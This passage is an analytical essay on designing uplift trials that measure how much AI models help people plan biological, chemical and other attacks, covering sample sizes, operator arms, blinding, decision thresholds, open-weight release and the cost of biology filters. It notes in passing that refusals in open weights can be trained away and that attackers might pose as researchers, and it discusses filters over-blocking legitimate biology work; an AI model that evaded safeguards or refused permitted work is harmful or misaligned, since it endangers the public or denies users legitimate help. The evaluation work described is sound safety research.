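Five arms of 64 would need 320 people, 128 of them experts, plus the operators. The Cambridge trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people. At that rate, 320 would cost about $4 million, before allowing for experts' higher pay. A written task would be much cheaper than eight weeks in a laboratory.

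Even 320 people would be too few to show that experts gain more than recruits. That comparison subtracts one uplift from another, so it includes the noise of four arms instead of two. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* estimates that such a comparison needs about four times the usual sample. In the example, detecting the 10-point difference between the two uplifts would take about 504 people, with 126 in each of four arms, compared with 128 for a simple two-arm trial.

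The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the sample from 64 to about 110 people per arm. When there is no earlier evidence about the size of the effect, they also recommend planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, or 6 to 8 points here. Following both recommendations would take about 170 to 300 people per arm.

The strict significance level makes sense for a claim that a product helps its users, because a false positive could mislead a young field. In a safety trial, missing a real effect may be the worse mistake, and a stricter level makes a miss more likely for any given number of participants. The usual 5% level is easier to defend there, provided the researchers report the full range of effects consistent with the data.

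### Which arms could be small

A study can use smaller groups where researchers expect large differences. If 64 recruits had the model and 30 had the model and an operator, the study could detect a difference of about 12 points, well below the 18 points the operator adds. Two arms of 15 experts each could detect a difference of 21 points, just under the experts' uplift of 22. The whole study would then need 188 people, plus the operators.

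These savings depend on guesses made in advance. Experts vary more in skill than novices do. If their standard deviation were 30 instead of 20, each expert arm would need about 30 people. The Cambridge trial was too small because the guesses about success rates were wrong.

The model-alone arm needs no participants, so the main cost is paying people to grade the model's work. Researchers can run it 50 times if they can afford the grading, but more runs only make the estimate of how one setup does on one task more precise. They don't measure how well the model would do with a better setup.

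With 15 experts per arm, the 95% confidence interval for their uplift would run from about 7 to 37 points, so the study would show that experts benefit from the model. But the interval for the difference between the experts' uplift and the recruits' would run from about −6 to 26 points, so the study couldn't show whether experts benefit more.

A small arm is also better at showing that something is possible than that it is impossible. If one expert working with an operator produces a dangerous plan, and other specialists confirm it, the study has shown that such people can do it. If ten try and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

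Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the ten-person laboratory pilot at Los Alamos, think researchers rely too much on a single significance test, given how much people differ and how hard outcomes are to measure. In their view, regulators don't currently need one unambiguous answer, and a good study should describe in detail how a model changes the way people work. For example, knowing how novices react to errors might suggest which kinds of instruction a model should refuse to give.

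With a small expert arm, researchers could read every conversation and see whether an operator helped by asking better questions, catching contradictions or discarding bad answers. But developers decide whether a model has crossed a threshold before they release it, and for that they need an estimate of how many people succeeded as well as a description of how they worked.

### Keeping the comparison fair

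The subtractions are valid only if the arms differ only in the factors being compared. Every arm needs the same task, tools and deadline, and the same model version with the same safeguards. OpenAI's 2024 study did not meet this condition because experts received a version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions, while students received one that refused them.

If the operator brings software that runs the model many times and compares the answers, the operator's measured contribution will include the value of the software. The study could give the same software to the recruits who work alone, so that only the skill differs. This would show more clearly why recruits fall short. Alternatively, the study could let the operator build anything and report the result as the value of a skilled person with their own tools, which is closer to a real attacker's situation.

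*Principles and Guidelines* recommends giving the control arm an interface with the same layout but with the AI features switched off. Otherwise, the benefit of a more convenient interface could be mistaken for help from the model. It also recommends scoring every arm with the same rubric, fixed in advance.

Graders should not know which arm produced a plan. That is difficult when the model's prose is easy to recognize, so the researchers could require a standard template and have an editor remove remarks about how the writer got an answer. The guidelines advise shuffling the plans and measuring how well graders agree. They suggest a minimum of 0.70 on a common scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

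#### What the operator may do

The operator must not supply knowledge of the field. Otherwise a recruit's score would rise because a second person knew the answer, a problem that made Esvelt's experiment on mirror bacteria hard to interpret. The operator could ask the recruit for details, rewrite a question, have the model check its own work, or compare several attempts, but not correct a biological fact or steer the model away from a topic they know to be unproductive. Researchers could log every message and have a specialist check for breaches of this rule.

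Choosing operators with no training in the field helps, but they will still learn from the sessions. An operator who works with ten recruits in turn on the same task will have seen nine attempts before the last one begins. Researchers could limit this learning by assigning each operator only two or three recruits, and could look for it by checking whether scores rise from one session to the next.

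Sharing operators also makes the sample less informative than its size suggests, because recruits who had the same operator will tend to get similar scores. If each operator works with *m* recruits, and *r* is the correlation between the scores of recruits who share one, then

effective number of recruits = actual number / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

With 30 recruits, three per operator and a correlation of 0.2, the arm carries as much information as about 21 independent recruits. The smallest difference it could detect would rise from 12 points to 14. Using only two operators for all 30 would be much worse, since a result could reflect one unusually good operator.

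A recruit with an operator has twice the labor of a recruit alone, which might account for some of the 18 points. Giving everybody else a partner with no special skill would remove the problem but nearly double the number of people. A partial fix that needs fewer people is to restrict the operator to handling the model, with the recruit doing everything else, and to report hours of work as well as scores. The experts' uplift has the same flaw, because experts in the control arm work alone.

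#### Choosing operators and measuring recruits

The study needs evidence that its operators are skilled, and how often people use AI and how they rate their own ability are both poor guides. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) screened volunteers with a short test. They read a fictional scenario and wrote an instruction for an AI assistant, and those who scored at least 3 out of 4 could take part. A panel of language models scored the instructions, and its average scores correlated at 0.83 with a human's.

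Researchers running an uplift trial could give every recruit this kind of test before assigning them to arms. They could then balance the arms on AI skill, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends, and see whether better prompters gained more. One written prompt is too easy a test for operators, because most of their work is spotting bad answers and recovering from them. A longer practice task in another field, with a known answer, would be more convincing.

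Most of the uplift researchers McCaslin and colleagues consulted want participants in a study of a model's maximum capability to have AI training, earlier experience with such tools, or both. But a course given only to the AI arm may also teach some biology, which the trial would then count as uplift. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving the course to every arm.

### Averages, best performers and the danger line

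In the invented results, the experts' mean score rises by 22 points and the recruits' by 12, so the experts' uplift is less than twice the recruits'. The gap is much wider when we count the people who reach the danger line of 70. Their share rises by about 2 percentage points among recruits and by 38 among experts, which is 17 times as much. Most recruits improve but stay below the line, while many experts start close enough to cross it with the model's help.

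A study should report both the mean score and the number of participants who score above the line. The mean uses every participant's score, so it can detect an effect in a fairly small sample. The count above the line is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it discards most of the information in the scores and so requires a larger sample. Confirming that the recruits' share had risen from 0.6% to 3% would require over 500 people per arm. The researchers should also set the line before seeing any results, so that they can't choose the one that gives the most favorable result.

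McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the highest score as well as the mean when a developer tests a model without human participants. A single dangerous answer can matter more than a reassuring average, and it may be an early sign of what better software could get from the model. The same reasoning supports reporting the highest score as well as the mean in human trials.

Highest scores are hard to compare between arms of different sizes. We would expect the best of 10 recruits with the model to score about 63, and the best of 64 to score about 79. The larger arm seems to cross the danger line only because more people tried. The share of recruits above the line and the average of the top tenth of each arm don't have this problem. Having new graders rescore the best plans would also help, since some will have come top because a grader was generous.

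### What people who run trials propose

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Only one of the 16 worked at an AI company. Two people coded each transcript for recurring themes, and the team published the results in March 2026. The interviews are a good record of what goes wrong in uplift trials, mostly from the point of view of academics and researchers at independent institutes.

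Changing skill with AI was a central problem. If recruits are less skilled than the users a developer is worried about, the result won't carry over to those users. Differences in skill between the trial's arms can also distort the comparison between them. One interviewee said that repeating a study with the same people six months later wouldn't give a clean comparison, because they would have become more familiar with language models.

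The interviewees suggested measuring AI skill during recruitment and using it to screen people, balancing the trial arms on experience, giving everyone introductory training, and adjusting for skill in the analysis. These steps make a trial's result easier to interpret, but they don't show what an expert user would have achieved, because adjusting for skill only works within the participants' range of skill.

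The model can also change during a study. An interviewee working on a cybersecurity study noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse many more requests, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Paskov and colleagues describe calls for developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study. The six-arm design would depend on this, especially if the researchers recruited novices first and experts some months later. If the model improved in between, the researchers would wrongly attribute the improvement to the experts' skill.

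Other proposals would help with cost and cheating. AI agents could stand in for participants in a pilot, to expose badly designed tasks before anyone pays for recruits. After a trial, an amnesty would let people in the control arm admit, without losing pay, that they had used a chatbot, so that the researchers could exclude their data. Paskov and colleagues group the proposals under nine headings, none of which is adding an arm with skilled operators.

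They also warn against relying on any single study and recommend drawing conclusions from several that use different methods. Adding arms doesn't solve this problem, because all six arms share one task. If that task is a poor stand-in for a real attack, all six scores will be wrong in the same way.

### A test with a decision rule

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) is the largest published attempt to tie an uplift trial to a threshold. The researchers, from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model on planning exercises for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They wanted to settle in advance who counts as a non-expert, what a plan must cover and how large an improvement matters.

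They recruited 527 non-experts. In every field but nuclear, participants needed at least one relevant college course, and nobody could have completed a degree in the subject. They worked in three groups:

| Group | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with the internet | Revised it with the model |
| Control only | Wrote a plan with the internet | – |
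| Model only | Wrote a plan with the model | – |

The design measures two kinds of uplift. *Generative uplift* is the advantage of people who had the model from the start over people who wrote a first plan without it. *Revisionist uplift* is the improvement in the crossover group's plans from the first day to the second. In at least one field the two moved in opposite directions, so measuring only one could have been misleading.

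At least two technical specialists and two specialists in security or terrorism graded each plan, without knowing whether its author had used the model. There were 67 graders in all. Gupta and colleagues counted either kind of uplift as material only if some measure of plan quality improved by at least 10% of its scale and the improvement was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

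Graders also judged whether the model's instruction was as good as that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The threshold was 10% of the sampled work.

| Field | Plans written with the model | Rated expert-level | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 90 | 69% | No |
| Biological | 94 | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 78 | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 91 | 26% | No |

The model passed the bar for expert-level instruction in all four fields, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as material uplift. In chemistry, the model often gave expert-level instruction, but the technical quality of the plans didn't improve enough to qualify. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when Amazon repeated the test.

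Setting the rule in advance is the framework's main strength, because it stops a developer from deciding afterwards that a result was too small to matter. But applying the rule reliably needs a large study. Each field had about 45 people in the model-only group and 90 in the groups it was compared with. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points out of 100, and the researchers corrected for 20 comparisons, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 14 points. It could easily have missed a difference of 10 points, the smallest that the rule counts as material, so a finding of "no material uplift" doesn't mean that the uplift was below 10%.

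In the revisionist comparison, the crossover group had four extra hours as well as the model, and nobody revised a plan for four hours without it. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra time. A control group that returned on the second day with only the internet would have shown how much.

The expert-level ratings cover only work done with the model, so they don't measure how good a plan people could write without it. This makes them closer to a measure of attained capability than of uplift. The framework also includes estimates of how likely the assisted plans were to succeed, and the average estimate is compared with how often real plots have succeeded. That comparison also lacks a control group, and an average can hide a few very good plans.

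Gupta and colleagues left out people with more expertise because, they argue, such people can already plan an attack, so including them would confuse existing ability with help from the model. That would happen if experts joined the same groups as novices. If experts had their own control arm, subtracting its results from those of experts who used the model would remove what experts could already do.

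Their second reason is that most developers' safety policies focus on whether a model newly enables people who posed no serious threat before. That justifies testing only non-experts when the threshold concerns non-experts, but not when it concerns teams backed by experts, as Anthropic's CB-2 does. Only a trial that includes experts could represent such a team. Finding enough experts would be hard even for a study of this size, which had 12 technical specialists in biology to grade the plans. Two small expert arms of 15 people each would need 30 experts to write them.

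## What can a developer conclude from a trial that finds little uplift?

Few developers run a trial as large as Amazon's before a release. In November 2026 the start-up Reflection AI ran a trial with only 20 people before releasing Beam, its first open-weight model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the participants as having no scientific or technical background and at most an undergraduate education. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model already available. None of the participants knew which model they had.

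Each person had five hours, and only the model for help, to write a plan for reconstructing a known pandemic virus in a laboratory. Nemesys Insights, which worked with Amazon, built a rubric of 14 weighted pass-or-fail items. These items made up 80% of the score, and the rest depended on how far the plan got through the necessary stages.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
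| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

One participant's score accounts for almost all of the difference between the means. If the participant who scored 56 had swapped models with a Beam user who scored zero, and both scores had stayed the same, the means would have been 6.0 for Beam and 1.0 for Kimi K3. Reflection AI acknowledged the outlier and the small sample. It saw a slight safety advantage for Beam in the scores, but said it could conclude only that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

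The trial had no internet-only group, which would normally make it impossible to estimate uplift. But scores can't fall below zero, so the average gain from a model can't exceed the average score with it. For these ten people, Beam's average uplift on this task was therefore at most 0.4 points. That supports the company's conclusion for similar people given five hours.

The conclusion is harder to accept for Kimi K3. One of its ten users scored 56 despite having no relevant education, which suggests that a few novices can get much more from the model than most do. Nobody knows whether that person was unusually good at prompting, very diligent or lucky. Reading that person's conversation with the model might have been more informative than comparing the average scores.

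### A task that nearly everyone fails

When almost everybody scores zero, a developer can't tell from the trial whether the model is useless or helps a great deal but not enough for a beginner to score any points. Suppose a model multiplies anyone's odds of writing a workable plan by four. The table shows the effect for a novice and for someone with training.

| | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Chance that ten such people all fail with it |
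|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1% | 4% | 67% |
| Trained person | 30% | 63% | less than 0.01% |

A trial with ten novices would most likely record no successes, and the developer might conclude that the model had no effect. Yet the same model would more than double a trained person's chance of success. This example assumes that the model helps novices and trained people in the same proportion. It may help trained people proportionally more or less, but a trial in which no novice succeeds couldn't show which.

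Reflection AI also tested 13 open models on four sets of biology questions, without human participants, and found evidence that Beam contains far more knowledge than the novices in the trial got from it.

| Test | Beam | Kimi K3 | Reference score for human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 48.5% | 59.3% | 33% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 52% | 50.5% | 21.1% |
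| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 61% | 60% | 31% |
| World-Class Biology | 37.9% | 47.9% | 14% |

Beam beat the expert reference on all four tests and had the highest score of any model on the pathogen test. Answering set questions isn't the same as guiding a person through a project. But a trained user would know what to ask, and these scores make it likely that Beam would often answer correctly. The company also ran two tests of longer DNA-design tasks. On one, Beam averaged 27.9%, but the best of its three attempts averaged 51.6%, so a user who could recognize the best attempt would do much better than one who took the first.

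Refusals may also have lowered the scores of participants who used Beam. In a separate test, Beam refused about 65% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than about 36%. Reflection AI calls the version in the trial a pre-launch checkpoint and doesn't say it was a helpful-only model. If refusals did lower scores, the result partly reflects a safeguard that anyone with the weights can train away, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss.

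### Marginal risk and a release that can't be undone

Reflection AI rates each serious risk by how much a release adds to what people can already do with comparable open models. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, the rating for a model that doesn't materially expand the threat. Its case for that rating relies more on Beam's ordinary position among the 13 models than on the trial's 20 participants.

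Under this rule a developer can release a dangerous model if an equally dangerous one is already available. That is reasonable for a single release, because Kimi K3 would still be available if Beam were withheld. But the rule causes problems when every developer applies it. If each of ten successive releases is 5% more capable than the best model before it, each increase may look immaterial, but the tenth model is 63% more capable than the one they started from. A developer can guard against this by estimating a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds to what is already available. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered both, and Mowshowitz welcomed this in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

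Because nobody can recall published weights, the evidence for releasing them has to be stronger. A simple formula suggests how much stronger:

expected harm = chance that the judgment is wrong × harm per month × months until someone corrects it

Suppose a company that keeps a model on its own servers runs a new trial every six months and corrects any mistake then. A company that publishes the weights can't correct mistakes this way, and people might go on using the model for five years, which is ten times as long. To keep expected harm the same, the second company's chance of being wrong has to be a tenth as large, for example 1% instead of 10%. The difference shrinks if better open models soon replace the published one, since the old weights then add little. It grows if people find better ways to use the old model.

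A trial with ten people per group can't provide that kind of assurance. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of novices could write a dangerous plan, a trial would need about 300 novices, and all of them would have to fail. Even then, the result wouldn't show what trained users could do. Reflection AI called the trial one piece of evidence and said the company was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

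Other proposals would make release more gradual. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the developer Thinking Machines, accepts that release is irreversible and recommends thorough safety testing, staged releases and help for defenders. The company is also studying whether training can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, in which a developer shares more of a model as it demonstrates the model's safety and restricts access where there is a credible threat. Both approaches give researchers time to find better elicitation methods before everyone has the weights, but neither lets a developer recall the weights afterwards.

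### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

Anthropic handles uncertainty differently for its two thresholds. For CB-1, which concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training, it applies safeguards without waiting for proof that a model has passed the threshold. In September 2026, it wrote that this was "difficult to say with full confidence", but it treated Mythos 5.1 as having the capability anyway. It therefore applied filters, access controls, payments to people who report ways around the safeguards, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic says that once such measures are in place, it may spend less time on whether a model has passed the threshold.

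Anthropic keeps its safeguards on if there is a reasonable possibility that a model could give serious help, so a trial in which novices gain little isn't enough to declare the model safe. Mythos 5.1 scored above Anthropic's marks for notable capability on two long virology tasks and on the Virology Capabilities Test, but did poorly on a DNA-design test whose grading the company distrusts. Anthropic concluded that the model "may" cross CB-1, which was enough to keep the safeguards on.

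The decision on CB-2, which concerns novel weapons and well-resourced teams, rests on judgment. Anthropic considered red-teaming by experts, the exercise that paired biologists with AI experts, and automated tests, which it calls necessary but not sufficient. It decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 mainly because of weaknesses such as a lack of new ideas and laboratory plans that ignored limits on space and staff. But it restricted advanced biology more tightly than it had for weaker models. When it released Mythos 5 in June, Anthropic had called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models.

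Using several kinds of evidence makes the decision less vulnerable to one badly designed trial, but harder for outsiders to check. After the November release of Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed that the model didn't reach CB-2 but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what result would have. The *Review of the CB risk determination*, which covered Mythos 5.1, found it "highly concerning" that the company hadn't disclosed any outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, though Anthropic had given outside testers a version of the model for other risks, such as autonomy.

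Whether uplift counts toward a threshold can also depend on the threshold's wording. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so a trial could find a large gain among trained biologists even if the model doesn't meet the threshold.

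Mowshowitz thinks replacing an expert is a reasonable scenario to prioritize, but worries about considering only that one. He also expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model seems dangerous without technically crossing it. He thinks their recent decisions have mostly been good, but that the bar for changing a rule while a release is pending should be much higher. A rule set in advance is useful only if the developer follows it when the result is inconvenient.

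OpenAI has also acted without conclusive evidence. Its 2025 system card, *ChatGPT agent*, says that the company treated its new agent as High in biology and chemistry, and turned on the corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met that standard. In 2026 OpenAI applied similar reasoning to hacking when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities, the level above High. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released that September, reports that this model does meet the Critical threshold for hacking. The overview gives no rating for biology, but it describes a more selective safeguard. OpenAI trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk.

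Neither OpenAI nor Reflection AI relies on an uplift trial alone. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations alongside outside research, experts' advice and monitoring after release. Monitoring can reveal uses that testers didn't think of, but it works only while the model runs on servers the developer can observe. Reflection AI can't monitor people who run Beam on their own machines, so it has to rely more on what it learns before release.

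### Trials twice a year

Righetti's proposals in his article for METR start from the observation that developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while a good laboratory trial takes months. Anthropic released Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 in about five months in 2026, so testing each one in a separate trial would be impractical.

He suggests running large trials about every six months, each with several models, and using benchmarks in between. The trials would show which benchmarks track real help. If a benchmark score doubled between two trials and novices' success barely changed, developers would learn to give the next increase little weight. If the two rose together, the benchmark would be a better guide to models that no trial had covered. Testing several models in each trial would matter because a couple of trials a year would otherwise give few points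 of comparison.

The plan assumes that developers can tighten safeguards later. Righetti thinks a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a model that stays on the company's servers, if misuse is unlikely. He says the plan fails if the release can't be reversed, the stakes are too high, or the gaps between trials are too long. The release of an open-weight model such as Beam can't be reversed.

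Money isn't the main obstacle. The Active Site trial, which found no significant effect on completing the core tasks, cost $1.9 million. That is within the range of what biology benchmarks cost to build:

| Study or benchmark | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | $0.4 million |
| Active Site trial | $1.9 million |
| LAB-Bench | $2.9 million |

Righetti points out that models now overtake experts on most new benchmarks within months, after which a benchmark can no longer rule out danger. Benchmarks may therefore be worse value than they seem, even though researchers can rerun them on every new model. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly easy once the laboratory and participants are in place, although detecting differences between models would take more people. At $1.9 million each, two trials a year would cost $3.8 million. AI companies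 could pool the money, or government institutes could run the trials.

Few people have the skills to run these trials. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year of concentrated work, including ethics approval, recruitment and designing the tasks. Righetti wants permanent teams that don't have to relearn the work for each trial. These teams could also begin piloting trials with experts now, which would leave time to improve the methods.

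He also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Reliable filters for biological and chemical requests probably took teams of engineers months to make. A company that starts after an alarming result would have to delay its release or release the model with untested filters. Starting early also gives it time to measure how often the filters block harmless questions. He thinks developers should decide in advance what result would make them switch the safeguards on.

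### The cost of false alarms

Instead of relying on trials with novices, a developer could test what experts can get from a model and set its safeguards accordingly. But the experts in such a test may represent very few real users, those with deep knowledge of biology, great skill with AI, plenty of time and a wish to kill. The test also leaves out obstacles such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. A developer that acted on the result alone might restrict millions of people to prevent something almost nobody would do.

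AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* applies a version of this argument to regulation. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when a risk is unacceptable and less burdensome measures would not reduce it. It also argues that governments should weigh proven risks against benefits and require a minimum level of confidence in the estimates. An expert's success in a simulated exercise might not meet that standard.

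Biology filters burden legitimate users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. When a filter fired, a less capable model, Opus 5, answered instead, even for people who wanted to understand a symptom or a laboratory result. In August, Anthropic changed the filters, and the number of biology questions diverted to Opus 5 fell by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology or drug development, because the filters continued to divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

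Harmless and harmful work overlap in these fields. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that reliably blocked work on toxins would also have hindered that research.

False alarms outnumber the attackers stopped because attackers are rare. Suppose a million people ask biology questions and ten of them are malicious. A filter that stops nine of the ten, and wrongly stops 1% of everyone else, blocks about 10,000 legitimate users, or more than 1,100 for each attacker it stops. If false alarms fell by 85%, the filter would still block about 170 legitimate users for each attacker it stops.

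Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the harm. Suppose the restrictions cost society $500 million a year in lost and delayed research, and a major outbreak would cost $1 trillion. The restrictions pay for themselves if they reduce the yearly chance of an outbreak by more than 0.05 percentage points:

$500 million / $1 trillion = 0.0005 = 0.05%

Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their estimate of that chance from 0.3% to 0.2% after learning the Active Site result, so the share of the risk that the restrictions would have to remove to be justified rose from a sixth to a quarter. That is a lot to expect of one company's filters, since the forecast includes accidents and attackers who use no AI. The $500 million figure is invented, and counting the value of lives lost would make the restrictions easier to justify. But the calculation shows that a trial that finds little uplift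 can legitimately weaken the case for restrictions without showing that they are unnecessary.

Some skilled and worrying users do exist, contrary to the charge that testers represent imaginary ones. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use could support biological weapons development. Anthropic also cites the 2026 threat assessment in which the US intelligence community judged that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Such programs face few of the practical obstacles that hold novices back.

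Anthropic also argues that its strict filters let most users, who weren't asking about biology, have Fable 5 earlier, by weeks or months. The company accepted many false alarms at first because it judged that a missed attack could be catastrophic, then reduced them as its filters improved.

Expert elicitation is most useful for deciding whom to restrict, and a novice trial also helps with that. The table compares the results a developer might get from running both, if it decided beforehand what level would be dangerous.

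| Novices with the model | Experts eliciting the model | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Below the dangerous level | Below it | Light safeguards, with another test when methods improve |
| Below it | Above it | Check how much the experts could do alone, and restrict advanced work to verified users |
| Above it | Above it | Strong safeguards for everyone |
| Above it | Below it | Repeat the expert test, because the experts missed something that novices found |

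Anthropic's current arrangement resembles the response in the second row, although the company also treats its models as possibly dangerous in less skilled hands. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of access. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has fewer. This reduces the burden on legitimate scientists, but they still have to apply and be approved. It also gives a skilled attacker a reason to pose as a legitimate researcher or to work for one.
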